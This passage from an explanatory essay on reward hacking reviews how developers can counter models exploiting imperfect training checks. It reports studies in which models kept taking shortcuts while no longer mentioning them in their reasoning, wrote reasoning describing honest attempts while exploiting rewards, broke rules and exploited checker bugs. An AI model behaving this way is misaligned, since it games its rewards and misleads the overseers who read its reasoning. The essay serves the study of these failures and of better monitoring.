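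If actual shortcuts rose in line with the features in the solutions, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have concluded that open discussion of shortcuts had fallen by 61%, and might have thought the penalty was working.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't show how often Google's released models leave shortcuts unmentioned. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

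### Keeping some checks out of training

Developers can keep some checks out of training and use them only to see whether training has gone wrong. The experiments on reward models and faulty checkers support this, because in each case a score that was not used in training revealed the damage. A probe of the model's internal states can serve the same purpose as long as nobody trains the model to satisfy it.

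Those experiments had an unusual advantage because the researchers held back a measure they had defined as the truth. A developer with a perfect check would normally train on it, so the checks developers hold back in practice also have errors. If neither the training check nor the held-back check detects deleted appointments, both scores can rise while the agent deletes more of them.

A check can also lose some of its independence if developers use it to choose a model. Suppose they train ten versions and release the one that scores highest on a held-back check. If the versions' true values and scores vary as in the example with an error variance of 9, the winner will score 4.9 on average, but its true value will average only 0.5. Choosing a model this way usually puts much less pressure on the check than training on it does, so the check may still detect a serious failure, but the winner's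 score will tend to overstate its true value.

Developers may be able to partly repair a check that training has damaged. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, started with a model whose code often failed hidden tests without its reasoning revealing this. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught 1.4% of these failures. The researchers then trained the model to write reasoning that carried more information about its output, without giving it any feedback from a monitor. The monitor then caught 37.4% of failures, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding length alone raised detection to only 3.9%, so longer reasoning wasn't the main cause. Even after the repair, the monitor missed more than 60% of failures.

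### Limiting how hard training pushes

If the true score rises before it falls, developers can try to stop training near the peak. But finding the peak requires some measurement of the true score, because the proxy keeps rising after it. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients of their curves changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so developers might be able to predict the peak from smaller experiments. Such predictions are not reliable for much more capable models, because the curves might not hold once a model can manipulate the proxy.

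A KL penalty limits training less abruptly than stopping early, by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the two methods had about the same effect on the true score. At any given distance from the starting point, a model trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but not a higher true score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend heavily on the training settings.

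In the attempt to reproduce MacDiarmid and colleagues' results, models trained with a KL penalty still learned to exploit the reward, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Models trained without the penalty showed more misalignment, but their reasoning was not misleading in this way. A limit on training can therefore improve results on tests for misalignment while making a model's reasoning a less reliable check on its behavior.

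### Combining checks with different errors

Averaging several proxies can cancel out some of their errors. If nine proxies each have an error variance of 9 and their errors are independent, their average has an error variance of 1. An average score of 4 then predicts a value of 2, while a score of 4 on a single proxy predicts a value of only 0.4.

The benefit is much smaller if the proxies tend to make the same mistakes. With $k$ proxies and a correlation of $\rho$ between any two errors, the variance of the average error is

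$$9\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, nine proxies reduce the variance only to 5, and the predicted value for a score of 4 is 0.67. An unlimited number of such proxies would raise the prediction only to 0.73. A second check is therefore most useful if it tests for something the first one misses.

Shen tested a check of this kind by subtracting a fixed penalty $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the record showed that the model had broken a rule. If $V_s$ is the highest score available by breaking the rules and $V_c$ is the highest available within them, then obeying the rules is the best strategy when

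$$\lambda > V_s - V_c$$

For example, if the best scores are 0.9 and 0.6, the penalty has to be more than 0.3. On 32 new tasks where the evidence changed partway through, training with a penalty raised the share of attempts that finished the task without breaking a rule from 53.1% to 89.1%. Both models did all of the real work, so the safety gain didn't come from doing less of it.

This is the strongest experimental support for combining checks, but the result depends on the simulated environment recording every violation. A real office has no complete record of broken rules, and many rules aren't written down. The penalty only partly removed violations a model had already learned, which is a reason to add it from the start.

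When a program can't detect a violation, developers can add a reward model or an AI judge to assess whether the answer does what the user intended. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) notes that running another model throughout training takes extra memory and computing time. The developers would also need to check whether the added model makes different mistakes from the program.

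### Refreshing the checks

Developers can correct a check before or during training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends running checkers on many generated answers before training, and comparing strict and lenient versions to find wrong answers that earn a reward. In its experiments, simple search and learning methods exploited realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and tool use to earn high rewards for incorrect work. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* instead used audits to correct the training signal. In a simple setting where each attempt is a single choice, this reduced reward hacking and increased the share of correct answers.

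For reward models, refreshing means collecting new human judgements of the answers the AI now gives. Gao and colleagues estimated that if developers use $k$ reward models in turn, each for an equal part of the distance $d$, the final true score rises by

$$\beta d \log k$$

Each doubling of $k$ therefore adds the same amount, so going from one reward model to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it experimentally. They also calculate that refreshing doesn't help with regressional noise.

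New judgements correct only the mistakes that the judges can see. People fooled by the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball would give the next reward model the same wrong label. An early measure used to predict a later outcome is even harder to update, because developers have to wait for the outcome.
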